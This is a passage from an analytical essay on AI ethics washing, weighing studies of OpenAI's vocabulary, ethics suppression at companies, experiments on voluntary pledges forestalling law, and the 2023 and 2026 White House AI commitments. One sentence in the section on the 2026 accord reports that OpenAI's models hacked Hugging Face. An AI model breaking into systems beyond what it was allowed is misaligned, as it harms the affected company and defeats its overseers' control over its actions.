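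Bietti's defence of philosophy does not rebut the charge of ethics washing, nor does she intend it to. The charge is about institutions that companies or governments use in place of binding rules, and these could do harm even if philosophy were as valuable as she believes. She agrees with most of the critics about such institutions and wants reform to begin mainly outside companies. It is unclear how many people dismiss ethics altogether, since Alston was joking and Nemitz was willing to leave some questions to it. Her argument matters more for what comes after the charge, when legislators have to decide what to forbid and need someone to give them reasons. Metzinger and Bergmann did this kind of ethical inquiry when they drew up their list of red lines, part of which the AI Act later made law.

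### Words and authority inside AI companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hardly uses the word "ethics", although much of this debate assumes that companies like to talk about it. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They used a computer to count terms belonging to 75 concepts, then read the articles that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word. They also examined its research publications.

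Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8 percent, contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical". In 2024, the peak year, the researchers counted 7 mentions of ethics, compared with 687 of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer and used the word only in describing his previous job at Uber. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but 7 of them used the word in the text. The word was more common in research publications. It appeared in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

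The word counts by Wilfley and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that they found significant ethics washing. A company that rarely mentions ethics is not making much of a display of it, and the study did not compare OpenAI's words with its conduct. The counts also do not support the statement that OpenAI "increasingly omits" ethical vocabulary, since mentions of ethics first appeared in the web articles in 2019 and peaked there in 2024. Talk of safety and risk grew, perhaps partly because OpenAI published more. Word counts can also mislead. The researchers noticed that "policy" in 2017 and 2018 mostly meant the rule by which a program chooses its actions.

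The study is more convincing on Green's question of who defines the problem. Wilfley and colleagues argue that a vocabulary of safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. But a debate about which risks are acceptable is ethical inquiry in Bietti's sense, whatever the participants call it.

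Companies can also employ people who take ethics seriously and then ignore them. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Ethics washing raises the question of whether a company's commitment is sincere, but ethics suppression can occur even when the commitment is sincere, because competition shortens the time for review and reviewers cannot delay a product or escalate their objections.

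Bietti's objection fits the case of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team. According to Green, Google tried to make them and their co-authors retract a paper on the limits and harms of large language models, which are central to its business. Both women lost their jobs, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. A team that existed only for show would not have produced a paper that Google wanted retracted. The researchers were doing the kind of inquiry that Bietti defends, but Google had the power to end it.

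Frimpong's study is weak evidence that competition causes such outcomes. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents coded by one researcher, and Frimpong acknowledges that these documents cannot reveal internal decisions. All four companies were chosen because they faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics or governance, so the study has no comparison firm with less competition or no such controversies. It found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counts the company as showing the risk. The study also advises regulators to check whether a company's reviewers can veto or delay a release, and to whom they report. This advice does not depend on the causal claim.

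### Philosophers on the payroll

Philosophers disagree about whether to take the industry's money. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, an August 2026 post from Biopolitical Philosophy, describes a line of "philosophical sell-outs" that runs from bioethicists to the ethicists whom AI companies now hire. According to the post, companies typically want a rubber stamp for their latest project and refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits. It calls the belief that companies have a legitimate interest in ethics "naïve, and in fact ridiculous", and refers doubters to "Marxism 101". This goes further than the complaint in Daily Nous about ethicists who lend funders respectability.

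A general theory of capitalism cannot show what a particular philosopher achieved at a particular company. Bietti accepts that many philosophers who take such work sincerely hope to do good, but she would ask whether they are allowed to question what their employer wants, and thinks their intentions are the wrong thing to examine. She also wants philosophers to disclose their funding and thinks companies should not be its main source.

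Bietti's examples suggest that companies are not open about their ethics work. Apple barred its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Lütge's defence of Facebook's gift, that outcomes are what count, works only if outsiders can see them. In-house ethicists could best answer the accusation of rubber-stamping with records of products they had delayed or stopped, but they can't do this if their company keeps their work confidential.

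## Whether voluntary commitments weaken support for law, and whether they are kept

Researchers have tested whether voluntary programmes weaken support for environmental laws by telling some people about a programme, telling others nothing about it, and comparing how strongly each group supports a law. One set of experiments supports the suspicion that companies can reduce the demand for binding law by acting first. These experiments cannot show how European politics would have developed without the expert group's guidelines.

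### How a pledge can reduce the demand for law

Laws can be placed on a line from lax to strict, with current law at *q* and a stricter proposed law at *p*. If the companies in an industry promise, before the legislature votes, to do more than current law requires, their commitment sits at *v*, between *q* and *p*. Anyone deciding whether to support the proposal then compares it with *v* instead of *q*, so the law seems to add less.

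Suppose everyone has an ideal degree of strictness and prefers the option closest to it. Without the pledge, people support the law if their ideal is above the midpoint between *q* and *p*. With the pledge, their ideal must be above the midpoint between *v* and *p*. If *q* is 0, *p* is 10 and *v* is 4, the threshold rises from 5 to 7, and everyone whose ideal lies between 5 and 7 stops supporting the law.

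These people have not necessarily made a mistake. Someone whose ideal is 6 is better off at 4 than at 10, provided the companies keep their word. If the companies quietly stay at 0, that person has given up a law that was somewhat too strict and gets nothing in return. The harm in forestalling regulation therefore depends a good deal on whether companies keep their pledges.

A pledge could also strengthen support for a law. Companies that make one admit that the problem is real, and if they can afford to fix it voluntarily, they can hardly argue that a law would ruin them. People who conclude this may want stricter rules than before, which could outweigh the higher threshold. Companies that have paid for improvements may also want a law that makes their competitors pay too.

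Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, government officials, and activists affiliated with Audubon, a bird conservation society. They described hypothetical voluntary environmental programmes and measured support for strict government rules on a 100-point scale. When every company in the industry joined but did little, support fell by 14 points from 69 among the activists, by about 10 from 50 among voters, and by 9 from 39 among officials. The programme removed between a fifth and a quarter of the support in each group, so the activists were hardly more resistant than the other two groups.

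When only half the companies joined, support barely changed among the Audubon affiliates and the public. If the same holds for AI, a single company's ethics board, such as Google's short-lived council, would do little to forestall regulation, whatever its effect on Google's reputation. A pledge by the whole industry would do more to forestall it, but one large company could undermine the pledge by staying out.

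The experiments measured opinions on American environmental issues, not effects on legislation. Participants had just read about the programme, whereas many voters never hear of a real one. In real politics, campaigners would also attack a weak pledge. The legal scholars David Dana and Janice Nadler found in 2019 that corporate action could also raise support for legislation. People may sometimes see a pledge as a solution and sometimes as proof that a solution is affordable. That would explain both results, but it would also make it hard to predict how people will respond to a pledge about AI.

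### Have AI pledges satisfied the public?

American AI companies have made pledges to the White House since July 2023, but most voters still appear to want binding rules. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that studies advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Asked whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, 65 percent chose required and 22 percent voluntary. Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62 to 24 percent. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50 percent.

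The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels and weighted the answers to match the electorate. The wording of some questions favored regulation. Where respondents had to choose between two policies, the widest margin, 78 to 8 percent, was for mandatory standards over no regulation. But the option for mandatory standards mentioned bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the option for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The questions about required review and government-led standards offered a more reasonable alternative and are closer to the dispute over voluntary ethics.

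Even a perfect poll of this kind could not show whether pledges weaken support for law, because that would require a comparison with similar voters who had lived without pledges. Without them, support for required review might have been 75 percent instead of 65. If its sample is sound, the poll does show that the pledges of the previous three years had not left most voters content with voluntary rules. It provides no evidence about the effect of the accord that six companies signed with President Trump that September.

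### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the first set of White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft, and labeling AI-generated sound and images.

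The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On paper, the commitments were therefore a stopgap until legislation, but there was no deadline for passing it. In the original version, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any yet released, so on the day of signing they applied to no model on the market.

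In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

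OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 52 percent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. These companies have the most to lose from strict rules on such models, so their high scores are equally consistent with a sincere interest in safety and a wish to forestall regulation.

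Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is harder to excuse because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

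The scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did, so they don't show that companies kept about half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero for security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could help thieves.

Other scores are probably too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some commitments were so vague that almost any constructive step would satisfy them.

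The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to sell them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, saying what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023 and set up no means of monitoring the companies. A voter who accepted the commitments in place of a law would have had no way to find out what the companies were doing.

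### The White House accord of 2026

The next pledge followed a run of AI security failures, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

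The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, whereas they could not check most of the 2023 commitments. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on time and still learn nothing about its models for years.

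Two of Wagner's six conditions for serious ethics are especially useful here. One is independent oversight from outside the organisation. The accord's auditors are outsiders, so it goes further than Google's council of volunteers or the 2023 commitments. But each company hires its own auditor. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law specifies what those auditors must examine and punishes those who sign false accounts. The board committee can only supplement outside oversight, since even independent directors belong to the company they oversee.

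The accord does worse on Wagner's other condition, a clear statement of how the commitments relate to law. Basu found only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". The accord's predecessor at least said that the commitments would last until regulation replaced them. The accord also does not specify what would trigger a law, a gap that Wagner found in the European Commission's plans in 2018. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. By contrast, OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a Californian statute on computer access.

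Accounts differ on whether the accord was meant to forestall legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu read this as a claim that the job was done. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force. But according to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a House task force's AI principles were already obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

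Most voters in the institute's poll wanted binding rules, so a placated public is a poor explanation for the lack of a general federal law on AI in the United States. More likely, the accord gives officials who already opposed legislation an argument against it. This differs from the effect Malhotra and colleagues observed in voters, though they also found that effect among officials, who were the least enthusiastic about strict rules to begin with. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six companies in the accord, and their absence might matter because the experiments suggest that partial membership persuades far fewer people. State legislatures, meanwhile, have continued to pass laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

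### Voluntary testing with compulsion behind it

By the summer of 2026, companies in the United States could no longer safely assume that they could ignore a voluntary scheme without consequences, though critics of voluntary ethics usually assume that they can. In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system of regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

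Within days, the government showed that it could compel companies anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes a directive to halt foreign use of the models. Anthropic withdrew them and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Companies have good reason to volunteer for testing after seeing a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks.

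This is a real objection to the ethics-washing charge, since a formally voluntary scheme can constrain companies more than many laws do. The 2026 accord may benefit from the same pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies might reasonably take this warning seriously even though the accord has no penalties.

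But a government can compel companies without the safeguards of ordinary law. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. When Conner wrote, four months after the order, the administration had not published the testing framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company could read the criteria and challenge a refusal, and the public could see whether officials had applied the same standard to everyone. Voters seem to want something like this. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68 percent preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20 percent preferred a lighter approach.

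Judged by Wagner's two conditions, the testing framework has roughly the opposite of the usual faults. The overseer is outside the company and has real power over it, but the framework's relation to law is even less clear than the accord's, because the order states that it creates no licence, yet the government can in effect withhold one. Wagner worried that companies would use voluntary ethics to escape the state's rules. Here the government avoids those rules too, since it can stop a model without first getting Congress to decide when it may do so.
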